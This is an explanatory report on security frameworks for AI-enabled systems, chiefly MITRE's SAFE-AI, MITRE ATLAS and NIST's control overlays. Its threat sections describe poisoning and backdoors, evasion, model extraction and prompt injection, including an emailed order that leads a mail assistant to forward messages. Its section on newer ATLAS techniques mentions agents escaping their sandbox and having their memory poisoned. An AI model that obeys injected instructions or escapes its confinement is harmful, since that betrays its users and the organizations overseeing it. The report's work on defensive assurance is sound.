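# Security frameworks for AI-enabled systems: SAFE-AI, its counterparts and their use in assurance

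## What are these frameworks for, and which ideas do they rest on?

A security framework for AI-enabled systems is a published guide that describes how someone could attack a system that contains AI, which safeguards reduce the danger, and how an assessor can check that they are in place. Government agencies use these guides to decide whether a system may run, and companies use them to persuade customers that a product deserves trust. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, published one such framework, SAFE-AI, in April 2025. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI-enabled system as an IT system that uses one or more AI technologies to infer, from its input, how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Examples include a spam filter and a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms.

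Most of an AI-enabled system is ordinary IT, such as servers, accounts, networks and databases, which can be attacked with methods that have nothing to do with AI. The frameworks exist because the AI part adds weaknesses that security staff used to conventional software may not think to look for.

### What AI adds to ordinary IT

Unlike a conventional program, whose behavior a programmer writes down, a machine-learning model gets its behavior from training. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large body of examples, so anyone who can change the examples can change the behavior. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that usually no single party controls all the data behind a large model. A dataset may be little more than a list of links to other people's servers, and an attacker who buys one of the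 listed domains can swap the content.

Models are also opaque. A reviewer who reads source code line by line has some hope of spotting a malicious routine, but a model's weights can't be read that way. This opacity matters more because most organizations use models trained by others. Training a large language model (LLM), which produces text, costs so much that most organizations take one from a vendor or an open-source project, and Kressel and colleagues see little or no way for them to determine what risks come with it. Vendors describe their training data poorly. Further training by the buyer doesn't reliably remove malicious behavior either, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such behavior was hidden and survived it.

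An AI system can also give different outputs for the same input. A chatbot that refuses a request nine times may comply on the tenth. Running a test once is reasonable for a login page, which will keep rejecting the same wrong password, but a single refusal from a chatbot is weaker evidence that it will refuse again.

### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2e2025) is the usual reference for the names of the attacks. It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and its use is voluntary. The research behind it includes more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024, by its own count, but a reader needs to know only five attacks to follow the frameworks.

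In *data poisoning*, an attacker inserts or alters training examples. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from incoming mail, so that it would let later malicious messages through. This kind of indiscriminate poisoning tends to show up as falling accuracy. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which is much harder to find because the model works normally except on inputs that contain a chosen trigger.

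*Evasion* changes a model's input without changing the model itself. For example, researchers caused a classifier to misidentify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. The scientific literature describes many elaborate methods for finding such alterations, though real criminals seem to manage with simpler ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple techniques like cropping, masking and blurring.

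In *model extraction*, an attacker steals a model by sending many queries to an online prediction service and working backward from the answers. The attacker can't get an exact copy, but can steal parts of even commercial language models. One team derived internal dimensions that the developers had never disclosed, along with one of the layers. What the attacker learns about the model's inner workings can also make other attacks easier, including evasion.

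*Leakage of sensitive data* happens because models memorize some of their training material. A language model given the opening words of a training passage that contained personal details will sometimes continue with the real email address or phone number. Kressel and colleagues conclude that if a model has changed in any way after exposure to sensitive records, its owner must treat the model itself as sensitive. They cite the Bell-LaPadula model, a long-standing principle of secure computing under which sensitive information should not flow from a more protected environment to a less protected one, as it would if such a model were copied back to a poorly guarded test server.

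*Prompt injection* is input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text. In the direct form, the user types something that overrides the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker's text is in a web page, document or message that the model reads, and the user is often the victim. For example, a stranger could email an order to forward certain messages to an outside address, and an assistant that reads an employee's mail could obey it. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but Vassilev and colleagues found no defense for language models that stops every known prompt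 injection technique.

That last point applies to more than prompt injection. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defenses because they appear to work, and some later stop working. One team that set out to break published defenses against evasion got past 13 of them. Differential privacy is one exception, because it mathematically guarantees a limit on how much an attacker can learn about any single record. Developers usually achieve it by adding noise during training, which tends to reduce the model's accuracy.

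### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS covers much of the same material but organizes it by what an attacker is trying to do at each point of an operation. It is a public knowledge base modeled on MITRE's older ATT&CK, which catalogs attacks on conventional computer systems. A *tactic* in ATLAS is the attacker's immediate purpose, such as getting into a system or carrying data out of it. A *technique* is a way of achieving that purpose. One technique can serve several tactics. In the version that Kressel and colleagues reproduce, prompt injection appears under initial access, persistence, privilege escalation and defense evasion. Two tactics are found only in ATLAS. One covers gaining access to a model, and an attacker who can send it queries is in a very different position from one who holds its weights. The other covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practice on.

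ATLAS is growing fast. The September 2025 data release held 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide from the cybersecurity training site CyberDefenders, lists 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques for the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, also counts 170, along with 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. If those figures are right, the number of techniques and sub-techniques grew by about half in eight months. MITRE has since switched to monthly releases, so a claim that a product or framework "covers ATLAS" means little without a version number.

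Since September 2025, the ATLAS data have graded techniques by the evidence behind them. The grade "feasible" means only that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, so a larger catalog does not by itself mean that the danger has grown.

### Controls, and the risk they leave

Besides knowing the attacks, an organization needs security controls, which are safeguards that it can implement and an assessor can check. NIST (2024) defines controls as countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, or that manage privacy risks. They can be technical, like encryption, or organizational, like a rule about who approves changes. NIST keeps a large catalog of them, Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53), which federal agencies use.

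Control AC-6 in that catalog, least privilege, requires that each user and program have only the access its task needs. If the mail assistant can read mail but has no permission to send it, it cannot carry out the stranger's order to forward emails. The injection still succeeds, because the model accepts a stranger's instructions, but AC-6 limits the damage. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this approach, in which designers assume that a model exposed to untrusted text will sooner or later misbehave and build the rest of the system accordingly.

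An agency rates each system as low, moderate or high impact, according to how much harm a breach would do. The rating determines a default set of controls, the *baseline*, so the agency does not have to go through the catalog from scratch each time. An *overlay* then adapts the baseline to one kind of system or use by adding or dropping controls and attaching guidance. For example, an overlay for AI assistants might keep AC-6 word for word and add a note that the assistant counts as a user whose permissions need limits. As of April 2025, NIST had not issued a revised catalog for AI-enabled systems, and Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI to fill the gap.

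*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the controls are working. The mail assistant that cannot send mail can still show its user a false summary because of something in a stranger's message. Someone has to accept that risk, transfer it (to an insurer, say) or manage it in some other way, perhaps with a contingency plan. Kressel and colleagues also list ignoring it as an option. Because so few defenses against attacks on AI come with guarantees, I expect residual risk to take up more of an official's attention for AI systems than for ordinary IT.

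### The RMF and the AI RMF

Federal agencies choose and check controls through NIST's Risk Management Framework, or RMF. It has seven steps, which NIST describes roughly as follows:

1. **Prepare:** the organization does the groundwork for managing security and privacy risks, such as assigning roles.
2. **Categorize:** it rates the system and the information in it by the impact of a possible loss.
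3. **Select:** it chooses controls from SP 800-53 in light of a risk assessment.
4. **Implement:** it puts the controls in place and documents how.
5. **Assess:** an assessor determines whether the controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired results.
6. **Authorize:** a senior official makes a risk-based decision on whether the system may operate.
7. **Monitor:** the organization keeps watching the controls and the risks to the system.

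Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, and Kressel and colleagues note that preparation precedes each of the other steps. The steps are therefore not quite the single pass that their numbering from one to seven suggests. SAFE-AI adds guidance on preparing, selecting and assessing, and leaves the remaining steps largely unchanged.

NIST also publishes an AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which is easily confused with the RMF. It is a separate, voluntary guide for anyone who designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI, and it covers trustworthiness in general. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. A bank whose lending model treats applicants unfairly therefore has a problem under the AI RMF even if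 no one attacks the model. Kressel and colleagues draw on both documents but leave fairness, equity, explainability and reliability out of SAFE-AI because they consider these not directly related to security.

### Four kinds of document, one name

People call nearly all of these documents frameworks, so readers can easily expect the wrong thing from one. Sorting them by what a reader can get from each helps avoid this.

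| Kind | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threat catalog | Ways to attack a system | MITRE ATLAS, NIST AI 100-2e2025 |
| Control catalog | Safeguards to choose from | SP 800-53, with its baselines and overlays |
| Risk process | Steps and responsibilities for deciding what to do | RMF, AI RMF |
| Certification scheme | Requirements, and rules for the independent body that checks them | Certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security |

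These kinds of framework overlap. ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2e2025 both list mitigations along with attacks. But the NIST report explicitly leaves aside how an organization should decide whether to develop or use an AI system, given the attacks and the weak defenses. That decision requires a risk process and a person with the authority to make it. SAFE-AI connects different kinds of framework by linking threats from ATLAS to controls from SP 800-53 for people who work within the RMF, but it provides no certificate.

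Assessment, authorization and certification are different things, but a supplier can easily use one term in place of another. *Assessment* checks the controls and produces findings about them. *Authorization* is a responsible official's decision, informed by those findings, on whether to let the system run and accept the residual risk. An official may authorize the mail assistant while two controls are still failing, because the office needs it and a repair is on the way, or may refuse it even though every control passed. *Certification* is a statement by an independent body that a product, system or organization meets a set of requirements. The certifier doesn't run the system or accept its risks, so an agency that buys a certified product still has to decide whether to authorize it.

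All this activity should produce *assurance*, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system has the properties claimed for it. Confidence comes in degrees, and a signature or certificate adds to it only as far as the evidence supports the claim. When a system's failure would be serious, developers sometimes write out the reasoning as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a top claim ("a malicious email cannot make the assistant disclose mail to outsiders") to smaller claims, and each smaller claim to the tests or analyses that support it.

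## How does SAFE-AI connect threats to security controls?

SAFE-AI is essentially a large lookup table with instructions for using it. An assessor who knows SP 800-53 well but has never examined an AI model can start from a threat, see which parts of the system it concerns, and find the controls to check there. Kressel and colleagues wrote it for people who write system security plans, design system architectures, or plan and carry out control assessments. The main text is ten pages long, and the tables linking threats to controls are in the roughly sixty pages of appendices that follow.

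The framework covers older kinds of machine learning as well as language models, and it includes accidents as well as attacks because both can have much the same consequences. Kressel and colleagues decided to leave out fairness, but one of the threats in their main table is "AI bias", which includes discriminatory treatment of particular groups, whether caused by an attacker or by unrepresentative training data. The exclusion is still reasonable, because a catalog of security and privacy controls is a poor source of fairness tests. However, an agency can complete the whole SAFE-AI process without finding out whether its system treats people fairly.

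### The IRS connection

According to the data-rights notice on the last page, MITRE produced the material for the US government under Treasury contract TIRNO-99-D-00005. HigherGov's *TIRNO99D00005*, an entry in a commercial database of government procurement, shows that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) awarded the contract in November 1998, and Federal Compass' *TIRNO99D00005*, from a similar database, also lists it under the IRS. The contract funds a Treasury research center that is run by MITRE and does cybersecurity assessments among other work. More than one agency can order work under the contract, and some of the money has come from the Census Bureau's budget, so the contract number alone doesn't prove that the IRS was the customer.

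SAFE-AI very probably grew out of work on IRS systems that read scanned forms, although Kressel and colleagues don't say so, and the title page presents the views as MITRE's and not as an official government position. Federal tax information is one of their three examples of sensitive information that could end up inside a model. In the row on evasion, they warn about forms that go straight through "without an IRS gatekeeper". In the row on content manipulation, they describe people changing numbers or formatting to fool Google DocumentAI, a commercial product that extracts data from documents.

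This origin would explain why some rows are much more specific than others. For example, "Metadata exposure" concerns what an outsider could infer about an organization's document processing from a service's request logs. Another row covers the permissions of software bots that handle sensitive records. A hospital could use both rows, but it would also have to identify threats that a tax agency had no reason to list.

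### The four system elements

Kressel and colleagues divide an AI-enabled system into four *system elements*:

- **Environment:** the infrastructure, network, computing power and storage.
- **AI platform:** the operating system, the application software and the AI software.
- **AI model:** the program and algorithms that turn input into predictions, recommendations or content.
- **AI data:** the data that developers use to train and tune models.

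For the mail assistant, the environment is the servers and the network. The platform includes the program that fetches messages and passes them to the model. The model may well come from a vendor, in which case the organization has probably never seen the data used to train it.

The division is useful because the same control can require different things in different parts of the system. In the environment, least privilege (AC-6) covers which accounts can reach the servers. On the platform, it also covers what a chat plugin may read, and for the data, it covers who can open the training set. An organization that reports having least privilege may have considered only one of these.

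Kressel and colleagues regard the four elements as a complete set and require each risk to be addressed in at least one of them, so an empty cell in the table is not necessarily an error. The fourth element, AI data, covers only data used to train or tune the model. It excludes emails that an assistant reads and company documents that a chatbot searches for answers. This may be why SAFE-AI lists no controls under AI data for either kind of prompt injection. However, one supply chain row mentions "operational data", so the boundary seems unsettled.

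### The matrix

The main table, in Appendix C, has one row for each of 40 threats. Each row describes the concern, lists SP 800-53 controls for each element, discusses the residual risk and gives the identifier of at least one related technique, nearly always from ATLAS.

Many of the threats, such as insiders, unpatched software, weak authentication and loss of power, would appear in a security review of any IT system. In those rows, Kressel and colleagues explain why AI makes the problem worse. Backups are harder because AI involves far more data than other software. Insiders are harder to deal with because AI developers tend not to follow the process controls of conventional software development. Denial of service is easier because AI needs expensive, specialized computing resources, which an attacker can overload. Other rows, such as those on poisoning and prompt injection, apply only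 to AI. The row on identity spoofing covers attackers who use AI, for example to imitate someone's voice and pass an identity check, which is a threat even to systems that contain no AI.

The following table shows the controls in two of the rows. SAFE-AI writes least privilege as AC-06-00 so that its lists sort correctly, but the table uses NIST's shorter form.

| | Loss of models | Indirect prompt injection |
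|---|---|---|
| Environment | Access enforcement (AC-3), least privilege (AC-6), least functionality (CM-7), out-of-band channels (SC-37) | None |
| AI platform | AC-3, separation of duties (AC-5), AC-6, event logging (AU-2), access restrictions for change (CM-5) | AC-6, audit record review (AU-6), CM-5, malicious code protection (SI-3), system monitoring (SI-4), information input validation (SI-10) |
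| AI model | AC-3, AC-5, AC-6, AU-2, content of audit records (AU-3), CM-5, CM-7, fail in a known state (SC-24), tainting (SI-20) | None |
| AI data | AC-6 | None |
| Related ATLAS technique | Erode Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) |

"Loss of models" covers the malicious destruction or corruption of a model. An attacker might get in through outdated software, weak access control or careless protection of assets. Kressel and colleagues consider access control key, especially control over who can write to the model. Most of the controls follow from this. AC-3 enforces permissions, AC-6 keeps them narrow, and AC-5 divides the work so that, for example, nobody can both alter a model and approve the alteration. CM-5 restricts who can make changes, while AU-2 and AU-3 record who did what to the model and when. CM-7 removes functions that the system doesn't need, which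 closes off some of the ways an attacker could get in. Another control, tainting, means marking a model so that its owner can tell whether someone has taken a copy out of the organization.

Kressel and colleagues note the residual risk that access control does not deal with insiders and that someone could corrupt a model unnoticed. They refer the reader to the insider threat row, which again lists AC-5 and AC-6, along with an insider threat program (PM-12) and monitoring.

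The "Loss of models" row omits system backup (CP-9), which would give an organization a spare copy of a lost model. CP-9 appears only in the "Backup capability limitations" row, and "Loss of models" doesn't refer to that row. It also omits SI-7, the control for checking the integrity of software and information, although SI-7 could reveal the unnoticed corruption that Kressel and colleagues worry about. An assessor has to find both controls by reading other rows of SAFE-AI.

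In the row on indirect prompt injection, Kressel and colleagues give the example of an attack that uses a plugin to send a user's conversation history to an outside website without their knowledge. All six controls in that row are for the platform.

Some of these controls carry over well from ordinary IT. AC-6 limits what a manipulated model can do. Monitoring and log review can catch an assistant that contacts a new address, whatever the cause. SI-10 and SI-3 are harder to apply. Input validation (SI-10) works best when valid input has a known form, as in a date field, but a legitimate email can contain almost any sentence, including an instruction. SI-3, which covers antivirus scanning, targets malicious code, but an injected prompt can be plain English with no code in it.

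Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that the controls can be only partly effective, because a malicious prompt can come from any source that the organization doesn't control. They add that a harmless-looking prompt may exploit unknown flaws in how the model responds. An assessor could therefore find all six controls in place and working, and an official would still have to decide whether to accept a substantial risk.

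The row on direct prompt injection repeats this discussion of residual risk word for word, even though the user types the malicious text in that case. It lists different controls, however, and leaves out least privilege (AC-6) and log review without explanation. A model with few permissions is safer whoever gave it the malicious instruction, so AC-6 surely belongs in both rows.

The matrix does not include how likely each threat is or how much damage it would do. Kressel and colleagues expect little residual risk from power supply attacks if an organization plans properly, yet the matrix does not rank these attacks below prompt injection. An agency has to rank the threats itself, as part of its ordinary risk assessment.

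### What changes in the RMF

Even in the three RMF steps that SAFE-AI adds to, an agency keeps its existing procedure.

NIST lists 18 tasks under *Prepare*, and Kressel and colleagues add AI-related guidance to four of them. They recommend that an organization include AI specialists among the people who manage its risks, reconsider how much AI-related risk it will tolerate, and use SAFE-AI in its organization-wide risk assessment. It should also check whether its *common controls*, which it sets up once and shares among many systems, still suit AI-enabled systems. A plausible example is a shared backup service, which may not have room for a model's datasets.

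Under *Select*, the organization uses the matrix to choose controls for all four elements, tailors them, allocates them to particular threats, and documents the result in the system security plan. SAFE-AI leaves the continuous monitoring strategy and senior leaders' approval of the plan unchanged. I think the allocation is the most valuable part because it turns one general claim about a control into several specific claims that someone can check.

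Appendix D lists the 100 controls that appear in the matrix. It is unclear how strongly SAFE-AI recommends them. In their statement of purpose, Kressel and colleagues describe controls that organizations should *consider* implementing, and they later call the 100 controls "potentially AI-affected". In the introduction to the list, they write more firmly that security plans for AI-enabled systems *should include* them. An agency that follows the introduction would have to justify every omission, while one that follows the statement of purpose could choose the controls it needs.

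In the *Assess* step, assessors add SAFE-AI's interview questions to their plan and identify which parts of a control an outside AI provider performs. Their reports and lists of repairs keep the usual format.

Kressel and colleagues changed so little so that assessment teams could remain productive within a process they already know. If AI threats are expressed in terms of existing controls, assessment plans need to change only where a control is affected. This approach makes sense if the aim is to get a framework into use quickly. The contents of the matrix give some evidence on the separate question of whether the existing controls are sufficient.

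### How much of the list is new

SAFE-AI gives the total number of its controls but no breakdown, so the counts in this section are my own. A column in its list shows which of NIST's baselines already contain each control.

| Baselines that contain the control | Number of controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low, moderate and high | 52 | Event logging (AU-2), vulnerability scanning (RA-5), system backup (CP-9) |
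| Moderate and high | 26 | Least privilege (AC-6), information input validation (SI-10) |
| High only | 7 | Penetration testing (CA-8), tamper resistance and detection (SR-9) |
| None | 15 | Provenance (SR-4), signed components (CM-14), tainting (SI-20) |

A moderate-impact system should therefore already have 78 of the 100 controls that SAFE-AI lists, so the list adds 22. It would add 48 to a low-impact system and 15 to a high-impact one. For moderate- and high-impact systems, then, most of the value has to come from applying existing controls to the AI parts, and an agency that only checks that each control is present will learn very little.

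Fifteen of the controls are outside all the baselines, so an agency that relies on a baseline alone would have no prompt to consider them. The controls on provenance and signed components help an organization establish where a model or a piece of software came from and whether someone has replaced it. Another requires human review of certain flows of information. Three cover where outside services process and store data, whether the storage is within US jurisdiction, and whether the customer controls the encryption keys. These three matter to an agency that buys its AI from a cloud provider.

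The list includes no controls from four of the 20 families in SP 800-53: incident response, media protection, personnel security, and the processing of personal information. The absence of incident response is the most surprising, because Kressel and colleagues tell organizations, in the rows on backdoors and zero-day exploits, to share information about errors and attacks with incident databases. The ordinary baselines already require agencies to have incident response controls, but SAFE-AI offers no control-level guidance on what to do differently when an incident involves a model. An appendix reprints the controls from a 2021 overlay for high value assets, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote for especially important federal systems. These include several incident response controls, but Kressel and colleagues do not adapt them to AI.

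The matrix also covers the four elements unevenly. Of its 40 rows, 36 list at least one control for the platform, 30 for the environment, 21 for the model and 18 for the data. Coverage is thinnest for the model and the data, which differ most from ordinary IT. Least privilege is the most common control, appearing in ten rows, followed by input validation in nine.

### A gap in SP 800-53 or in the mapping?

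Two rows of the matrix contain very few controls. For model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's code, parameters or training data, the matrix lists only one control, supply chain controls and processes (SR-3), and assigns it to the model. For evasion, it lists three controls for the platform and none for the model. A reader could take these gaps as evidence that SP 800-53 offers almost nothing against attacks on AI.

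In the case of model poisoning, that would be a mistake. In the prose of that row, Kressel and colleagues recommend controlling access to models and data, testing continually, and recording what normal data and normal performance look like. SP 800-53 has controls for much of this, and SAFE-AI uses them elsewhere. The row on loss of models includes access restrictions (AC-3 and CM-5), the row on backdoors includes integrity checks (SI-7) and penetration testing (CA-8), and the row on data poisoning includes monitoring and input validation for the training data. Kressel and colleagues did not carry these controls over to the model poisoning row, so the gap is in the mapping. An assessor can fill it by reading the related rows together, but only after noticing that the prose and the controls don't match.

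Evasion is harder to address. The three platform controls monitor for atypical use of accounts (AC-2(12)), detect information that policy prohibits (AC-4(15)), and validate input (SI-10). None of them would do much about a road sign with stickers on it, because the photograph is a valid image and nobody is misusing an account. Defending the model itself would mean training it to withstand altered inputs and measuring how often it still fails. None of the 100 controls explicitly requires this. An assessor could stretch the general control on assessments (CA-2) to cover it, but would have to decide alone what kinds of alteration to test and what failure rate to tolerate.

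This looks like a gap in SP 800-53, whose fifth revision dates from 2020 and covers information systems in general. A new control would help only partly. NIST could require developers to test for evasion, but it can't require a reliable defense, because researchers haven't found one yet. MITRE could fix the model-poisoning row by copying in controls from elsewhere in the same table, but fixing the evasion row would take further research as well as a better catalog.

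### Errors in the tables

Some of the tables are inconsistent. The matrix lists provenance (SR-4) for AI data in two rows, one on the supply chain for training and operational data and the other on bias. The list of 100 controls marks SR-4 only for the platform and the model. An agency that works from the list instead of the matrix could overlook where its training data came from, although an interview question under a different control covers this.

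Some of SAFE-AI's links to ATLAS are imprecise. The matrix's row on denial of service cites a technique called Cost Harvesting, although the copy of ATLAS in SAFE-AI's own appendix includes Denial of ML Service. The row on configuration errors cites Active Scanning, which is a way an attacker might find such errors rather than an error itself. Kressel and colleagues claim only that SAFE-AI addresses many of the ATLAS techniques, and the matrix cites 25 of the 52 in their copy. It doesn't cite LLM Jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions, but its row on direct prompt injection describes much the same attack. The matrix can therefore cover a threat without citing the corresponding ATLAS technique.

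Kressel and colleagues also reproduce a list of 12 AI risks and credit it to the AI RMF, which NIST published in January 2023. The list comes from NIST's generative AI profile (AI 600-1) of July 2024, a companion document that applies the AI RMF to systems that generate content. This matters because organizations are supposed to consult the AI RMF on AI risks when they reconsider their risk tolerance in the Prepare step, and they won't find the list there. Many of the 12 risks, such as obscene content and environmental impact, are harms that generative AI can cause and have little to do with attacks on a system, so the list would be a poor starting point for an agency with, for example, a fraud-detection model.

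In a row on the supply chain, Kressel and colleagues refer to "the Solar Winds attack of 2023", but the attack became public in December 2020. Intruders had planted malicious code in updates to network-management software from the company SolarWinds. Kressel and colleagues are still right that a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, may not help a customer if an attacker has compromised the process that builds the product.

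These errors don't undermine the method, but an agency should check each row before copying it into a security plan.

### Newer ATLAS techniques

MITRE appears to have published no later version of SAFE-AI. It also has a program with a similar name, Secure AI. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) describes the program as an effort by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research organization, to expand ATLAS, share incident reports, find vulnerabilities and rehearse attacks. The program does not aim to choose controls from SP 800-53, and its yearly phases are not new editions of SAFE-AI.

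SAFE-AI reflects ATLAS as it stood in late 2024. Its reference list dates the ATLAS website to 20 December 2024, and the copy of ATLAS in its appendix includes techniques such as Discover LLM Hallucinations, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) announced that September. That copy has 14 tactics and 52 techniques, so it predates most of the recent growth of ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the phase of Secure AI that ended with the April 2026 update added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than ten mitigations.

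Many of the additions to ATLAS concern AI agents, which use tools to take actions. MITRE published the first group, developed with the security company Zenity, in September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, counts 14 of them and dates them to October. CyberDefenders lists three techniques absent from SAFE-AI's copy of ATLAS. In *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, an attacker offers a malicious tool through a marketplace and waits for someone to connect an agent to it. *Escape to Host* means breaking out of the sandbox or container meant to confine a program. In *AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory*, an attacker plants text in the memory an agent keeps for later use.

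SAFE-AI's rows on insecure plugins and the supply chain cover some of the danger from a malicious tool, and process isolation (SC-39) makes it harder to escape from a sandbox. The matrix doesn't cover poisoned memory well. The closest row is the one on indirect prompt injection, but planted text can keep influencing an agent long after the email or web page that carried it is gone. Stored memory also isn't training or tuning data, so it falls outside SAFE-AI's definition of AI data, and an assessor who follows the four elements has no obvious place to ask who can write to it.

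## What do the US government's own control overlays for AI add?

NIST began writing its own AI control overlays four months after MITRE published SAFE-AI to fill a gap in NIST's guidance, but it hasn't finished any of them. The most detailed text so far is a twelve-page outline from January 2026 with eleven worked examples. The outline already improves on SAFE-AI in places, especially in covering evasion and explaining how familiar controls apply to a model.

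### The plan

In August 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper proposing overlays for five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI development. It also opened a Slack channel where anyone interested could help develop them. NIST had already published overlays for industrial control systems, email and the technology supply chain.

The January outline, in which NIST (2026) set out a series of reports under the number IR 8605, puts both kinds of agent system in one volume:

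| Planned report | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology | How to read and combine the overlays |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Screening résumés |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | An assistant that summarizes internal documents |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Protecting a model's weights |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, singly or in groups | Software that carries out tasks with little supervision |

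NIST originally called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. It became COSIS on 20 October 2026, according to the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The name changed because an executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order defines SI as the same technologies that the law already calls AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so the overlays still cover ordinary systems like résumé screeners. The concept paper and the outline keep the name COSAiS because the order doesn't require agencies to alter older documents, as the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows.

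### How NIST builds an overlay

NIST first described its method at an online event in September 2025. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, proposed choosing a use case, assessing the risks that AI brings to it, selecting and tailoring controls for those risks, and then looking for gaps in an organization's existing practices. Their example, model poisoning, had an open-ended list of 11 controls, including least privilege, control of configuration changes, integrity checks, monitoring and supply chain controls. Of these, SAFE-AI's row on model poisoning has only supply chain controls. Pillitteri and Vassilev called their example notional, but it supports the view that the gap in that row comes from SAFE-AI's mapping and not from SP 800-53.

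By January 2026 the method had changed somewhat. NIST now proposes three steps:

1. **Map the attacks.** NIST takes the attacks and mitigations in its own taxonomy, AI 100-2e2025, and finds the SP 800-53 controls that bear on them. The taxonomy gives each attack a code, which the overlay can cite.
2. **Identify what the organization should already have.** NIST assumes that the AI system is of moderate impact and that the organization has implemented the moderate baseline.
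3. **Tailor the controls to the use case.** NIST can change a control's wording, fill in a value that the catalog leaves open, or add to the discussion that accompanies the control.

In the second step, NIST's outline keeps the controls that are already in the moderate baseline and marks them as such. Five of the eleven worked examples are baseline controls. I think NIST is right to keep them, since an agency that skipped least privilege because it had already implemented it would miss the guidance on applying it to a model.

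The assumption of a moderate baseline is more troublesome. The outline includes some *control enhancements*, which strengthen a control and have a number in parentheses, without the control they strengthen. NIST assumes that the organization already has the underlying control, but an organization with a low-impact system may not. The low baseline omits developer testing (SA-11), for example. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives and intends to revisit the assumption. It designed its earlier overlay for industrial control systems for all three impact levels, and could do the same here.

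### The entry for least privilege

Each worked example follows the same template. The entry for least privilege, which the outline writes as AC-06, looks like this in condensed form:

| Field | Entry for AC-6 |
|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Lifecycle phase | Continuous |
| Assumptions | The organization may control access to the AI system through its existing identity and access management |
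| Tailoring | Additional discussion |
| Related attacks | NISTAML.011 (model poisoning) and NISTAML.013 (data poisoning) |

Most of the value is in the discussion. NIST extends least privilege beyond human users to services, models, AI agents and *pipelines*, the automated processes that prepare data and train a model. It suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that runs the finished model and the tools that monitor it. It also wants each service account limited to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

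Suppose a factory uses a model to predict when its machines will fail. The training pipeline needs to read old sensor data and save new versions of the model, but the prediction service only needs to read the current version. If both use one account, an attacker who takes over the prediction service can overwrite the model. Giving each its own account, with only the access it needs, prevents this and lets the logs show which service did what. SAFE-AI's matrix shows which parts of the system AC-6 concerns, but this entry also identifies the accounts to check.

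However, NIST only asks organizations to "consider" separate identities. All eleven examples add discussion, which in SP 800-53 explains a control without adding requirements, and none changes what a control requires. Only the entry on vulnerability scanning (RA-5) also fills in a value that the control leaves open. It has the organization scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organization sets according to risk. An assessor can check this by comparing the dates of the last model update and the last scan. The assessor has weaker grounds for objecting if training and prediction share an account, because the advice on separate identities appears only in the discussion.

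Pillitteri and Vassilev cite as an advantage that assessors can use the overlays with the existing assessment procedures in SP 800-53A, the companion to the control catalog. This will save work, but those procedures test the controls as written in the catalog. Assessors will have to add the AI-specific checks themselves unless NIST turns more of its discussion into requirements or open values.

### Lifecycle stages and use cases

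NIST divides an AI system's life into stages, unlike SAFE-AI, which divides the system into parts. The stages are *model training*, when the model learns from data, *model deployment*, when it goes into service, and *model maintenance*, which covers later updates. NIST labels controls that apply throughout "continuous", including five of the eleven examples.

The stages indicate when a control matters most. For example, the outline assigns preventing data exfiltration (SC-7(10)) to deployment and maintenance. NIST reasons that conventional IT methods may be enough to stop data leaving during development, but a deployed model can reveal information about itself or its training data through normal use. Other labels are harder to follow. Baseline configuration (CM-2), the record of how a system is set up, applies to training and maintenance but not deployment, although an organization that buys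 a finished model surely needs a record of what it put into service. One control is marked with all three stages instead of "continuous", and NIST has not yet written the definitions that would explain the difference. There is also no stage for retiring a model, even though Pillitteri and Vassilev had named secure decommissioning as a need the guidance should meet.

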